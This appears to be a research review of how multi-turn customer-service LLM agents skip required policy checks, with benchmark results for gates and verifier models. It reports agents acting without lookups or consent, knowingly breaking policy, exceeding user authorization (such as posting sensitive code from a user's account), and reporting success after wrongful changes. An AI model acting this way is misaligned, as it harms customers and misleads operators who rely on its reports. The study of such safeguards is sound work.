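# Verification steps and external tool calls as policy safeguards for multi-turn LLM agents

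## What does an agent have to verify before it acts?

An LLM agent is a large language model that works in a loop. It reads the conversation so far, either replies or sends a request to an outside program, reads the response, and repeats this until the job is done. Companies use such agents to answer customers, change bookings, issue refunds and manage accounts. The operator gives the agent a policy, which is a set of written rules on what it may do and which steps must come first, and tools, which are functions in the operator's own software. Before it changes anything, the agent normally has to look up a record, check whether the customer is eligible and get the customer's consent. A competent clerk does this by habit, but it is harder to get a language model to do it every time over a long conversation with a customer who may be mistaken or lying.

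### The agent loop and a cancelled flight

The model can access the operator's database only through tool calls, which are structured requests made up of a function's name and its arguments. The program around the model runs the function and adds the result to the conversation as text. Read-only calls just fetch information, and an agent can usually repeat them with little downside. Mutating calls change something outside the conversation, such as when they cancel a booking, charge a card or send a voucher. The full record of messages, calls and results is called the trajectory.

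*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from τ²-bench, a set of test conversations. A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel her flight, gives the reservation number, and says she booked it that morning. The airline lets anyone cancel within 24 hours of booking, so if she is right, she qualifies and the agent could cancel at once.

Before cancelling a reservation, a careful agent asks the customer for her user ID. It then calls `get_reservation_details`, a read-only tool, and compares the creation time in the record with the current time. It asks why she wants to cancel, describes what it is about to do, and calls `cancel_reservation` only after she says yes. The airline's rules allow one tool call at a time and no message alongside it, so her single request takes the agent about six turns, where a turn is one message or one call.

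An agent that cancels a booking without checking the record gets the same result as one that checks first, but only if the customer is honest. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration page for a policy-enforcement system, describes a τ²-bench task in which the customer claims to have booked this morning, but the reservation is 13 days old. In the next task, the customer lies about having insurance. Nothing in the opening message distinguishes these customers from honest ones, so the agent has to check the record.

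### What the airline policy requires

The agent usually receives its policy only through the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation. The template in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) consists of a few lines that cast the model as a customer service agent who should "always follow the policy", followed by the full policy document. This is convenient because companies already have their rules in prose for human staff, a language model can read prose, and an operator can change a rule by editing a sentence. But it can also mean that the rules exist nowhere else in the system. The airline policy includes a warning that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules, "so the agent must make sure the rules apply before calling the API" (the functions through which other programs use the booking software).

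These are the policy's requirements for a cancellation. Any one of the four grounds is enough.

| Step | Wording in the policy | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | "The user must provide their user id" | The customer's message |
| Find the booking | "the agent should help locate it using available tools" | The customer, or a lookup of her profile |
| Ask the reason | "change of plan, airline cancelled flight, or other reasons" | The customer's message |
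| Rule out a trip already begun | "any portion of the flight has already been flown" | Flight dates and status; if so, transfer to a human |
| Ground: recent booking | "made within the last 24 hrs" | Creation time in the reservation |
| Ground: airline's doing | "The flight is cancelled by airline" | Flight status |
| Ground: cabin | "It is a business flight" | Cabin class in the reservation |
| Ground: insurance | "the reason for cancellation is covered by insurance" | Insurance entry in the reservation, plus the reason she gave |
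| Consent | "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes)" | The conversation |

The policy sets the current time at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, so the 24-hour cancellation window covers bookings made since 3 p.m. on 14 May. A booking made on the morning of 15 May can be cancelled regardless of cabin or insurance. The 13-day-old reservation falls outside the window, but the agent can't refuse to cancel it just because the customer made a false claim about the date. It still has to check the cabin, the insurance and the reason for cancelling, because a customer with a business ticket, or with insurance and a covered reason, is entitled to cancel anyway.

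The wording leaves gaps that a human clerk would fill without thinking. The consent rule applies to "any actions that update the booking database", and a bracket after those words lists booking and changing flights, baggage, cabins and passenger details, but not cancelling. The retail policy in the same benchmark does list cancelling. The natural reading is that the airline's bracket only gives examples, so the agent may cancel only after the user agrees. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, read the original version of the benchmark that way when they corrected its tasks. Anyone who turned the rule into program code would still have to decide whether it covers cancelling.

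The cancellation section also does not explicitly require that the reservation belong to the person who gives the user ID, although this is an obvious check and each reservation record includes its owner's ID. Another ground for cancellation is that the airline has cancelled the flight. Checking this requires the flight's status, but the airline domain had no dedicated tool for looking it up until Rabinovich and colleagues added one for their experiments.

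### Kinds of rule, kinds of tool

Some of these requirements are state-decidable, meaning a program can check them using only the call's arguments and the stored data. For example, to check the 24-hour window, a program uses the reservation number to look up the creation time and subtracts it from the current time. It can check cabin class and flight status with similar lookups.

Under the policy, insurance covers cancellation for health or weather reasons, but a program can check only part of this condition. The database records whether the customer bought insurance, but not why she is cancelling. `cancel_reservation` takes only a reservation number, so her reason appears only in the conversation. An operator could add a reason field to the tool, but the program would then be testing what the agent entered, which may not match what the customer said.

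A procedural requirement is a rule about the steps an agent takes, such as obtaining confirmation or reading a record first. Whether an airline customer said yes is recorded in the trajectory, not in the airline's reservations. The retail policy provides a particularly clear example. The agent must authenticate the customer by email, or by name and zip code, "even when the user already provides the user id", so it has to make the lookup even if it returns the same ID the customer gave.

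Some procedural requirements are much easier for a program to test than others. A program can check whether the agent read a reservation before cancelling it by searching the list of earlier calls, but deciding whether "fine, whatever" counts as explicit consent to cancel one particular booking requires interpreting language.

The damage from a missed check depends on the tool. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, distinguish permissive tools from self-enforcing ones. A permissive tool carries out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. For example, an airline's `cancel_reservation` may check that the reservation exists, set its status to cancelled and return normally, whatever the fare or date. A self-enforcing tool checks its own preconditions. A retail cancellation tool may check that the order is still pending and the reason is accepted, and return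 an error without changing anything if either check fails.

A permissive tool returns no error when it carries out a wrongful cancellation, so the agent has nothing to react to. The agent may report that all went well, and an operator who reads the transcript sees an ordinary successful conversation. One company can have both permissive and self-enforcing tools. The telecom policy in τ²-bench warns that the tool for sending payment requests does not check whether the bill is overdue, so the agent must check. Because the benchmark's designers chose its tools, it cannot show how common permissive tools are in real companies' systems.

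### The benchmarks behind most of the evidence

Most measurements of these checks come from one family of simulations. Sierra, the company that maintains it, also builds customer-service agents. The original simulation, τ-bench, dates from June 2024, according to Sierra's March 2026 announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*. τ-bench had two domains, an airline and a retail shop, and its 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added telecom support. Each domain has a policy, a fictional database and a set of tools. The airline domain has 500 users, 2,000 reservations, six tools that write to the database and six that only read it.

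A second language model plays the customer. It receives a short scenario with a name, a goal, some facts and some preferences, and instructions to reveal information only when the agent asks for it. In one retail scenario, the customer wants to drop an air purifier from an order. If he can't, he will cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. In the telecom domain, the customer also has its own 30 tools for operating an imaginary phone, and the agent has to talk it through using them.

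Barres and colleagues had people annotate conversations and found that the simulated customer made errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. The errors were serious enough to make the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively. An agent therefore sometimes fails an airline task because of the simulated customer's errors, and can't realistically be expected to score 100%.

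In the airline and retail domains, each task has a reference list of correct tool calls, and the agent passes if its final database state matches the one those calls would have produced. On some tasks, it must also have told the customer certain facts. In telecom, small programs test the end state directly, for example by checking whether the phone now has service. Final-state scoring is objective and needs few resources. It detects when an agent cancels the 13-day-old booking without grounds, but not when an agent cancels this morning's booking without checking it first, which Rabinovich and colleagues call a near-miss.

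For each run, Cuadron and colleagues counted how far the numbers of mutating and read-only calls departed from those in a successful reference run, then fitted a logistic regression for success. Across three models, each extra or missing mutating call cut the odds of success by 87 to 96% in the airline domain and by 55 to 92% in retail, compared with 1 to 19% for read-only calls. This is a good argument for putting safeguards on mutating calls, which made up only 14 to 18% of all steps, so checking only them would leave most of a conversation undisturbed. But some of the gap follows from the scoring, since an unnecessary cancellation changes the database, unlike an unnecessary lookup, so the regression is not evidence that skipping lookups is harmless.

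Cuadron and colleagues manually reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench and found reference solutions that broke the policy. One sent a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. Another cancelled a reservation without checking whether it was eligible. An agent that checked properly would have been marked wrong on these tasks. The reviewers also judged the customer's instructions too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks, for example when a customer pays with "the credit card" but has two on file. They estimated that these faults capped airline scores at about 70% and retail scores at about 92%. The faults persisted in τ²-bench.

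Their corrected tasks, and the corresponding version for τ²-bench, usually called τ²-verified, changed scores a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 45.3% on the original airline tasks and 78.9% on the corrected ones, with no safeguard added in either case. Qwen3-Thinking, an open-weight model, rose only from 49.3% to 58.5%. So faulty tasks caused a fair part of what looked like agents' unreliability in 2024 and 2025, and a score on the original tasks is much less informative than one on the corrected set. Sierra added many of the fixes to the official benchmark in March 2026. The curated set on the *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard for agents, drops 24 of the 50 airline tasks altogether.

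A policy does not always fit in the system prompt. In the banking domain that Sierra added in 2026, the rules are spread over 698 documents, and the agent has to find the relevant ones before it can follow them. The best model at release, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, succeeded on about 25% of tasks, and on about 40% when it received the right documents without having to search for them.

### Measuring consistency with pass^k

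An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it fails on the same tasks every time. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest has a 50% success rate, and so does one with a 50% chance of failing on every task. An operator can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but this isn't possible with the second because it could fail on any task.

The measure for this is pass^k, the estimated chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k independent trials, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeds in c of n recorded trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

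C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c, and is zero when k is larger than c. The fraction is the probability that k trials drawn at random from the n recorded ones are all successes. With three successes in four trials it comes to 3/4 = 0.75 for k = 1, to 3/6 = 0.5 for k = 2, and to 0 for k = 4. The obvious shortcut, raising the success rate to the power k, would give 0.56 for k = 2. With few trials the shortcut comes out too high on average, and the fraction does not.

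For the two imaginary agents above, pass^4 is 50% for the first and about 6% for the second. Real agents fall in between. Reddy and colleagues ran gpt-4o-mini, a cheap, older model, five times on each of the 50 airline tasks. Its pass^1 was 29.6% and its pass^5 was 8.0%, meaning it succeeded all five times on four tasks.

### Where a check can sit

By default, the operator puts the policy in the agent's prompt and leaves the check to the agent, but nothing else ensures that it looks at the reservation before cancelling. A second language model, called a verifier, can read the conversation and judge whether the policy allows the proposed cancellation. A gate, which is code placed in front of the tool, can intercept the call, fetch the creation time itself and allow or reject the cancellation. Or the operator can build the check into `cancel_reservation`, so that the tool refuses to cancel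 ineligible reservations no matter who calls it.

Since the early 1970s, designers of secure operating systems have used the term "reference monitor" for a component that every access must pass through, that the programs it controls cannot alter, and that is small enough for people to examine thoroughly. A policy in a system prompt fails the first condition, because the model can issue a call without applying the relevant rule. A gate in front of every mutating tool can meet that condition for tool calls, but not for the agent's messages, which go straight to the customer. A gate that blocks a wrongful refund therefore does not stop the agent from promising one.

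## How often do agents skip required checks, and why?

Agents whose only safeguard is the policy in their prompt skip required lookups fairly often. In simulated airline conversations where the agent made a change, six models skipped a necessary lookup but still got the right result 8 to 17% of the time. These figures exclude cases where the missing check would have changed the answer. In those cases, the agent breaks the policy and the benchmark records an ordinary failure.

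### Right result, no lookup

Near-misses are awkward to count, because the database ends up the same whether or not the agent looked. In March 2026, Rabinovich and colleagues got around this by working out what the agent should have read and then searching the trajectory for it. They relied on ToolGuard, an earlier system from the same IBM group, in which a language model turns a written policy into short Python functions for each mutating tool. The function for `cancel_reservation`, for example, fetches the reservation and compares its creation time with the clock. ToolGuard normally blocks calls during a conversation, but Rabinovich and colleagues ran its functions afterwards, on finished conversations:

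1. Find a mutating call in the trajectory and note its arguments.
2. Run the policy function for that tool with the same arguments.
3. Each time the function uses a read-only tool, search the agent's earlier tool calls for the same lookup, or for another that returned the same information.
4. If there is no such lookup and the conversation still ended with the correct database, count a near-miss.

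Step 3 has to accept substitutes because an agent can use either a flight search or a status lookup to learn that a flight is available. A customer's statement is not an acceptable substitute.

Their second example comes from a clinic's appointment assistant. A patient asks for an appointment, gives a customer number and says, "I am a Gold member". Membership affects the discount, so the agent should look it up before calculating the payment. Virtually every model skipped the lookup. If the patient really is a Gold member, the price is right and the conversation passes a final-state test despite the skipped lookup, but a patient who lies also gets the discount. Rabinovich and colleagues give no counts for the clinic, so the example only illustrates the problem.

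To test the search in step 3, one of the researchers labelled about 400 airline conversations by hand. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the labels exactly. Search code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also caught every near-miss, but more than half of its flags were wrong, so it put the near-miss rate at 17 to 20% of all conversations, compared with 7% in the hand labels. The main results use Claude's code. Anyone repeating the test on another company's policy would need to label conversations again.

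Each model attempted the 50 corrected airline tasks four times:

| Model | Failed runs | Runs with a mutating call, of 200 | Near-misses, as a share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 48.0% | 98 | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.0% | 97 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.9% | 85 | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.5% | 116 | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 39.9% | 93 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 61.1% | 144 | 8.4% |

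The last column slightly understates the problem because its denominator includes failed runs (Qwen2.5-72b failed 61% of the time, so its 144 runs can't all be successes). The share among successful runs with a mutating call must be higher. Qwen2.5-72b also often made changes that the task didn't call for, so its low figure isn't a sign of care. Models' rates of outright policy violations and near-misses were not clearly related.

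Agents skipped checks most often before changing flights, and the check they skipped most was looking up the flight's status. Agents in the standard benchmark don't have the status tool, so part of the count is specific to this experiment. Agents also charged or refunded the payment method shown in the old reservation without checking that it was still in the customer's account, an omission that isn't specific to this experiment.

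The method covers only lookups, not consent or other steps that happen in the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) splits the airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 can't be verified from a call's arguments because they depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup. The rate for all kinds of skipped steps is therefore probably above 8 to 17%.

### Five ways a call can be wrong

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the calls that violate a policy. The researchers turned parts of the airline, retail and telecom policies into 45 rules in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and put a gate in front of every tool to apply them. Five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 tasks twice with the gate and once without it. The gate stopped 1,702 calls. The researchers also replayed the conversations without the gate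 to see which calls broke the rules and which of those changed the database.

| Category | What is wrong | Calls stopped by the gate | Without the gate: calls (took effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization failure | The customer has not confirmed, or the record is someone else's | 572 | 13 (0) |
| Invalid invocation | The tool is not the agent's to call, or the arguments are malformed | 551 | 312 (0) |
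| Temporal incompatibility | A required earlier step is missing | 411 | 187 (17) |
| Policy prohibition | The policy forbids the call even with every other condition met | 313 | 40 (3) |
| State incompatibility | The record is in the wrong state, such as a flight that has departed | 157 | 36 (14) |

A call can fall into several categories, so the columns add up to more than the number of calls. Two of the rows include skipped checks. The 411 calls with a missing earlier step mostly came from agents that acted before authenticating the customer or reading the record, but 164 of them broke only rules that Sankar and colleagues had made stricter than the benchmark's policy. In 338 of the authorization failures, the agent tried to change something without the customer's confirmation. Most of the invalid calls were unrelated to checks and came from telecom agents that tried to operate the customer's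 phone themselves.

The count of 1,702 blocked calls also overstates how many separate mistakes the agents made, because an agent often resends a blocked call. Those calls correspond to 1,146 different actions. The consent figures depend on a language model that was used in place of a confirmation screen and sometimes made mistakes.

Without the gate, 33 forbidden calls took effect, in 28 of 1,390 conversations (2%). About half of those calls lacked a required earlier step. The 2% rate looks much better than the airline results above, partly because the replay couldn't test consent and because many forbidden calls in retail presumably failed when the tools checked some conditions themselves. A language model that read the same conversations against the full policy flagged 9.7% of them, though it made errors and was one of the five models under test. The true rate for these small models probably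 lies between the two figures.

### Doing more than the user allowed

An agent can also complete its task correctly but do something extra that nobody authorized. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measured this for agents that work for an individual user instead of a company. It expanded 44 documented cases of agents overstepping into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and one or more actions that lie outside the instruction. In one task, the user wants help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix.

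The test software doesn't block the forbidden action, but the agent can always finish the task without it, and a simulated user answers if the agent asks. Four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took at least one forbidden action in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination of model and program to 26.6% for the worst. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completion doesn't indicate whether the agent followed its instructions.

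The tasks recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so this rate doesn't describe everyday work. But the scoring counts only the forbidden actions listed for each task, so it misses other ways of overstepping. A language model did the scoring, and it agreed with a human on 97 of 100 sampled runs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in what might lead the agent to overstep. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressures from the user's instructions or the working environment, and in 17.6% of runs with planted malicious instructions. Protecting agents against attackers would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

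Agents asked the user something before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and overstepped in 14.0% of those, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after adjusting for model, program, reasoning effort and subject area. This may mean that agents should ask more, though the simulated user refused every forbidden action that an agent proposed, so a well-aimed question was bound to help. Agents that asked may also have been behaving more cautiously in those runs anyway.

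### How current models score

Newer models score much higher on the benchmarks than those in the near-miss study. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, a 2026 update, reports that the best models routinely score above 80% on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. On 29 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* with 79.9%. OpenRouter passes requests on to different model providers and runs the test to compare them, so its figure is only a rough guide to the model. For a workshop in August 2026, Reddy and colleagues used their own set-up and measured GPT-5.2 at 61.2% on the airline tasks with no safeguard.

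An airline score of 80% may be near the practical maximum because the simulated customer makes errors. An agent could also reach that score while skipping many required lookups, because a run that skips a lookup but still reaches the correct outcome counts as a success.

Agents have more room to improve on the banking tasks. Later in 2026, Sierra reported a score of 37.4% for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, up from about 25% for the best model in March. Newer models score higher in Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking*, an undated ranking by an independent tester, with Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Even these leaders fail about half the time, though none of the scores separates skipped checks from other mistakes.

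### Why agents skip checks

The simplest reason agents skip a check is that they seem to have the answer already. The clinic patient has said she is a Gold member, and the airline customer has said she booked this morning. If the customer is honest, looking it up takes an extra turn and doesn't change the outcome. Language models also tend to accept what users tell them. Even when the customer has said nothing, the agent may rely on an earlier tool result that looks current but isn't, as with the old payment method.

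An agent could also look up the facts, learn that the policy forbids an action, and do it anyway. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes a test of this on 20 airline tasks. Three open-weight agents could call a tool that truthfully reported whether the policy allowed an action, or received the answer when they read a reservation. They broke the policy when they hadn't checked, but never after learning that the action was forbidden. The test was small, with one attempt per task. Older commercial models look worse. In published airline trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, 227 of 894 mutating calls broke the policy, and the analysis classed 60 violations as knowing, which more lookups would not have prevented.

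**Rules that change other rules.** Whether insurance lets an airline customer cancel depends on her reason and on whether she has already flown part of the trip. An agent that applies one of these rules without the others may check the wrong thing or stop checking too early. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle such dependencies. Models read 1,000 finished conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three versions of a policy, and had to identify which rules the chatbot had broken. The simplest version had about 16 independent rules. The next added exceptions, which waive another rule in certain circumstances, and conditional rules, which make another rule stricter, bringing the total to about 29. The hardest rewrote everything in invented terms so that models couldn't rely on what they knew about privacy or fraud.

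GPT-5.5 named exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases with independent rules, 35.3% with exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% with invented terms. With independent rules, models often matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the chatbot had denied it. When rules had exceptions, a common mistake was to apply an exception because a single phrase resembled its trigger, missing the context that ruled it out. An airline agent could make this mistake when a customer mentions her insurance.

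There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Naming all five to seven broken rules is a much stricter test than deciding whether one customer may cancel. The policies concerned safety, not customer service, and Zhang, He and colleagues didn't measure how trained people would do. When GPT-5.5 judged one rule at a time, with the related rules laid out for it, it got 51.5% of the cases with exceptions and conditions exactly right, up from 35.3%. This suggests that much of the difficulty is keeping track of a whole policy at once.

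More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 with complicated policies, because it helps a model work out what they require, but made little difference with simple ones. It apparently doesn't make agents more likely to stay within their instructions. In experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, the overall rate of overstepping was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort.

**Agents can skip a check because they no longer have the instruction.** A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the program around it often shortens or drops older material, which may include instructions. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), this apparently happened in February 2026 to an email agent whose user had told it to wait for her approval. A policy in the system prompt is safer than an instruction given along the way, because the program normally resends the system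 prompt with every request to the model. Rules that the agent looked up itself and conditions that the customer mentioned early on don't have this protection. There is less evidence for this reason than for the others. Zhang, Li and colleagues used short tasks, so their results can't show how overstepping changes with task length.

In the banking domain, an agent may never retrieve the rule it needs. Weaker agents searched the documents once at the start and relied on what they found. If a customer later mentioned a medical emergency, these agents didn't look for the different procedure that might apply. According to Sierra, the strongest agents kept searching as the conversation changed, without searching more overall. GPT-5.5 made about 9 searches per task, compared with 19 for GPT-5.2.

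A banking customer may make several requests in one conversation, such as disputing a transaction and raising her credit limit. The two policies affect each other, so the agent has to find both and act in the right order, and later it has to reject a claim from the customer that contradicts the policy. The average banking task takes 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. In the voice tests that Sierra announced in March 2026, agents from three providers sometimes completed one part of a request and forgot the rest. Many models also did everything the banking task required and then took an action without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card.

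### How small lapses add up

Suppose a conversation requires ten checks and the agent carries out each with probability 0.98. If lapses are independent, the chance that it completes all ten is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

and the chance that it does so in four conversations running is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

An agent that performs each required check 98% of the time therefore has a less than 50% chance of completing four such conversations without skipping one. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to perform each check about 99.87% of the time.

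Whether lapses within a conversation are independent has a limited effect on the share of conversations without any. If lapses tend to occur in the same conversations, more conversations have none. But with ten checks, each done 98% of the time, the chance of a conversation without lapses is between 80% and 98%, whatever the pattern. If lapses are independent, the chance is near the bottom of that range.

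The same arithmetic explains part of the SafePyramid results. GPT-5.5 got everything right in 54.0% of cases with about 16 rules. If it judged every rule independently and equally well, it got each one right 96% of the time, and with 29 rules it would get everything right in about 33% of cases. The actual figure was 35.3%, so having more rules is enough to explain GPT-5.5's first drop. It isn't enough to explain the results for Claude Opus 4.7 (38% calculated, 30.4% actual) or for GPT-5.5 on the policies with invented terms (28% calculated, 12.9% actual).

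The gpt-4o-mini baseline from Reddy and colleagues' gate experiment can help test whether repeated attempts at the same task are independent. The model's success rate was 29.6%. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, its pass^5, the rate of succeeding on all five attempts, would be 0.296⁵, or about 0.2%. It was actually 8.0%, roughly 35 times higher.

Since there were five attempts per task, the published values of pass^1 to pass^5 (29.6%, 16.8%, 11.6%, 9.2% and 8.0%) are enough to work out how many of the 50 tasks the model passed how many times:

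| Successes in five attempts | Tasks | Tasks expected if all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 8 | 18.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.1 |

Failures cluster by task. The 21 tasks that the model never passed account for 105 of its 176 failures. After passing a task once, it had a 57% chance of passing on another attempt, compared with 18% after failing once. Some of these tasks may be hard for reasons unrelated to checking, such as long calculations or a confused simulated customer, but at least one clearly involves a missing check. In that task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation. Without a gate, gpt-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 got it right at most once in 16 attempts.

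Newer models show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of attempts at the banking tasks. If the tasks had all been equally hard, it would have passed about 2% of them four times in a row, but it did so on 20.6%. A higher average doesn't always come with more consistency. In Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* (undated), the model at its highest reasoning setting scored 67.7% on average and 0.538 out of 1 for how consistently it passed or failed the same task. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* (undated) reports a lower average, 60.3%, but a higher consistency score, 0.795.

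Because failures cluster, repeated trials can reveal the kinds of request that an agent nearly always gets wrong, and the operator can put a safeguard on those or send them to a person. Retrying is much less useful, particularly because 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool returning an error, so nothing would prompt a second attempt. On 25 of the 50 tasks, the model sometimes passed and sometimes failed. For requests like these, one successful trial before launch is weak evidence that the agent will make the necessary checks next time.

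## Can a language model check each action before it runs?

An extra model call before each mutating call can make an agent much more reliable at refusing what the policy forbids, but it does far less to help the agent complete changes the policy allows. The best evidence for this comes from PolicyGuard, a checking system that researchers at the Korean university KAIST published in June 2026.

### The agent's own second look

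Having the acting agent review its own plan takes less compute than any other check. Anthropic tried this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, by adding a "think" tool that only gives the model a place to write. The model can call it partway through a task to work out, for example, which rules apply to the record it has just read. With the tool and a prompt containing examples of how to reason about airline requests, the model's success rate on τ-bench's airline tasks rose from 37.0% to 57.0%. The tool alone helped less. Anthropic now recommends the model's built-in extended thinking instead in most cases.

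Models also tend to judge their own actions leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate how correct or risky an action was, either in the conversation that had produced the action or in a new conversation where the user's message contained it. On coding tasks, ratings made in a new conversation were higher for a working patch than for a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated its patch in the same reply that produced it.

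The model's judgment depended on where the action appeared in the conversation. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, and more room to reason didn't consistently help. Asking an agent "are you sure?" as a follow-up is easy to build, but it places the action where the model judged it less well. The tests used short tasks, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a long service conversation.

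Agents seem to check their work routinely, at least on technical tasks. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten command-line agents. The agents tried to verify their finished work 99.5% of the time, and when a check indicated an error, it was right 93% of the time. But they missed many errors and repaired only about half of those they correctly found.

### How PolicyGuard checks a call

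PolicyGuard uses a verifier, a separate model call with its own prompt, for the review. The first step below runs once per policy, and the rest run during conversations.

1. A language model sorts the operator's tools into mutating and read-only, then turns the policy into a checklist for each mutating tool. Each requirement says what would satisfy it, such as a particular lookup or something the customer said. Another model call compares the checklists with the policy and corrects them.
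2. When the agent issues a mutating call, the surrounding program holds it. Read-only calls go straight through.
3. The verifier receives the pending call, the full policy, the tool's checklist and the conversation so far, including tool results.
4. It marks each requirement as met or not met. Its prompt tells it to trust values that a tool result confirms, and not values that the customer merely claims.
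5. It passes or blocks the call. An unmet requirement doesn't automatically lead to a block, because the policy text takes precedence over the checklist.
6. After a block, the program discards the call and sends the agent a remediation, a message of one to three sentences that names the missing step and what to do next.

In τ²-bench, a customer says she booked this morning, but the record shows she booked 13 days ago. Suppose she has an economy ticket and no insurance, and the airline hasn't cancelled the flight. The table shows how the verifier should judge two attempts to call `cancel_reservation`, one made immediately and one made after the agent's lookups and questions.

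| Requirement | Immediate call | Call after the lookups |
|---|---|---|
| User ID | Met | Met |
| Reservation identified | Met | Met |
| Reason for cancelling | Not met, the agent never asked | Met, a change of plan |
| No part of the trip flown | Not met, the agent hasn't read the record | Met |
| One of the four grounds | Not met, there is only her word for the date | Not met, none applies |
| Explicit yes | Not met | Met |
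| Verdict | Block: read the reservation, then ask for her reason | Block: tell her the booking doesn't qualify |

The check would also block the agent's first call for an honest customer who did book this morning. The agent would then read the record and get her reason and consent, and its second call would pass.

According to the labels in *PolicyGuard*, 29 of the airline policy's requirements can't be checked from a call's arguments alone. Ten of these depend only on a lookup, which program code could make. The other 19, or 44% of the whole policy, depend at least partly on the conversation, and they are the main reason to use a language model for the check.

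### Results on the airline tasks

The researchers ran 50 airline tasks four times each, with and without the verifier. The same model served as agent and verifier, so any improvement couldn't come from using a stronger model as the verifier. The right response was to refuse in 24 tasks and to make a change in the other 26. Pass^4 is the share of tasks that the agent got right in all four trials.

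| Agent and verifier | pass^4 | Refusal tasks always passed, of 24 | Change tasks always passed, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.46 → 0.58 | 18 → 24 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 → 0.78 | 23 → 24 | 13 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 → 0.60 | 18 → 24 | 6 → 6 |

For GPT 5.4 and Gemini, the whole net gain came from refusals. Gemini's average success rate didn't rise with the verifier (70.0% without it, 69.5% with it), but Gemini succeeded more consistently on the same tasks.

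The 95% confidence interval for the gain in pass^4 runs from 0.02 to 0.24 for GPT 5.4 and from 0.00 to 0.26 for Gemini, so Gemini's gain on its own is borderline. Claude gained only three tasks, so the researchers ran four more trials of each Claude set-up. The gain in average success over all eight trials was 0.04, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.075.

The verifier's effect is clearer when the three models' results are pooled. Out of 150 pairs of model and task, the verifier turned 20 from a fail into a pass on pass^4, and 5 from a pass into a fail (p = 0.003). On refusal tasks, 13 pairs improved and none got worse (p < 0.001), while on change tasks, 7 improved and 5 got worse (p = 0.56). This is evidence that the verifier improves refusals, and therefore the overall score, but not that it helps models complete permitted changes. The p-values are probably somewhat too small, because all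 three models attempted the same tasks.

This also means the gain depends on how often customers ask for things they can't have. Nearly half of the airline tasks call for a refusal, presumably a much larger share than at a real airline. In retail, where only 7 of 114 tasks do, the number of tasks GPT 5.4 always passed rose from 68 to 69. In telecom it rose from 22 to 23. Much of the telecom work happens in the conversation, which doesn't trigger a verifier that checks only mutating calls.

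The verifier also let many skipped lookups through. Among the changes that agents carried out in the airline's change tasks, the share lacking a required lookup fell from 14.7% to 4.2% for Claude, but only from 33.8% to 29.1% for GPT 5.4 and from 18.5% to 15.9% for Gemini. A prompt telling the verifier to insist on tool results therefore doesn't guarantee that it will. These are shares of calls, so they aren't comparable with the near-miss rates that Rabinovich and colleagues measured per conversation.

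### Second pass or separate verifier?

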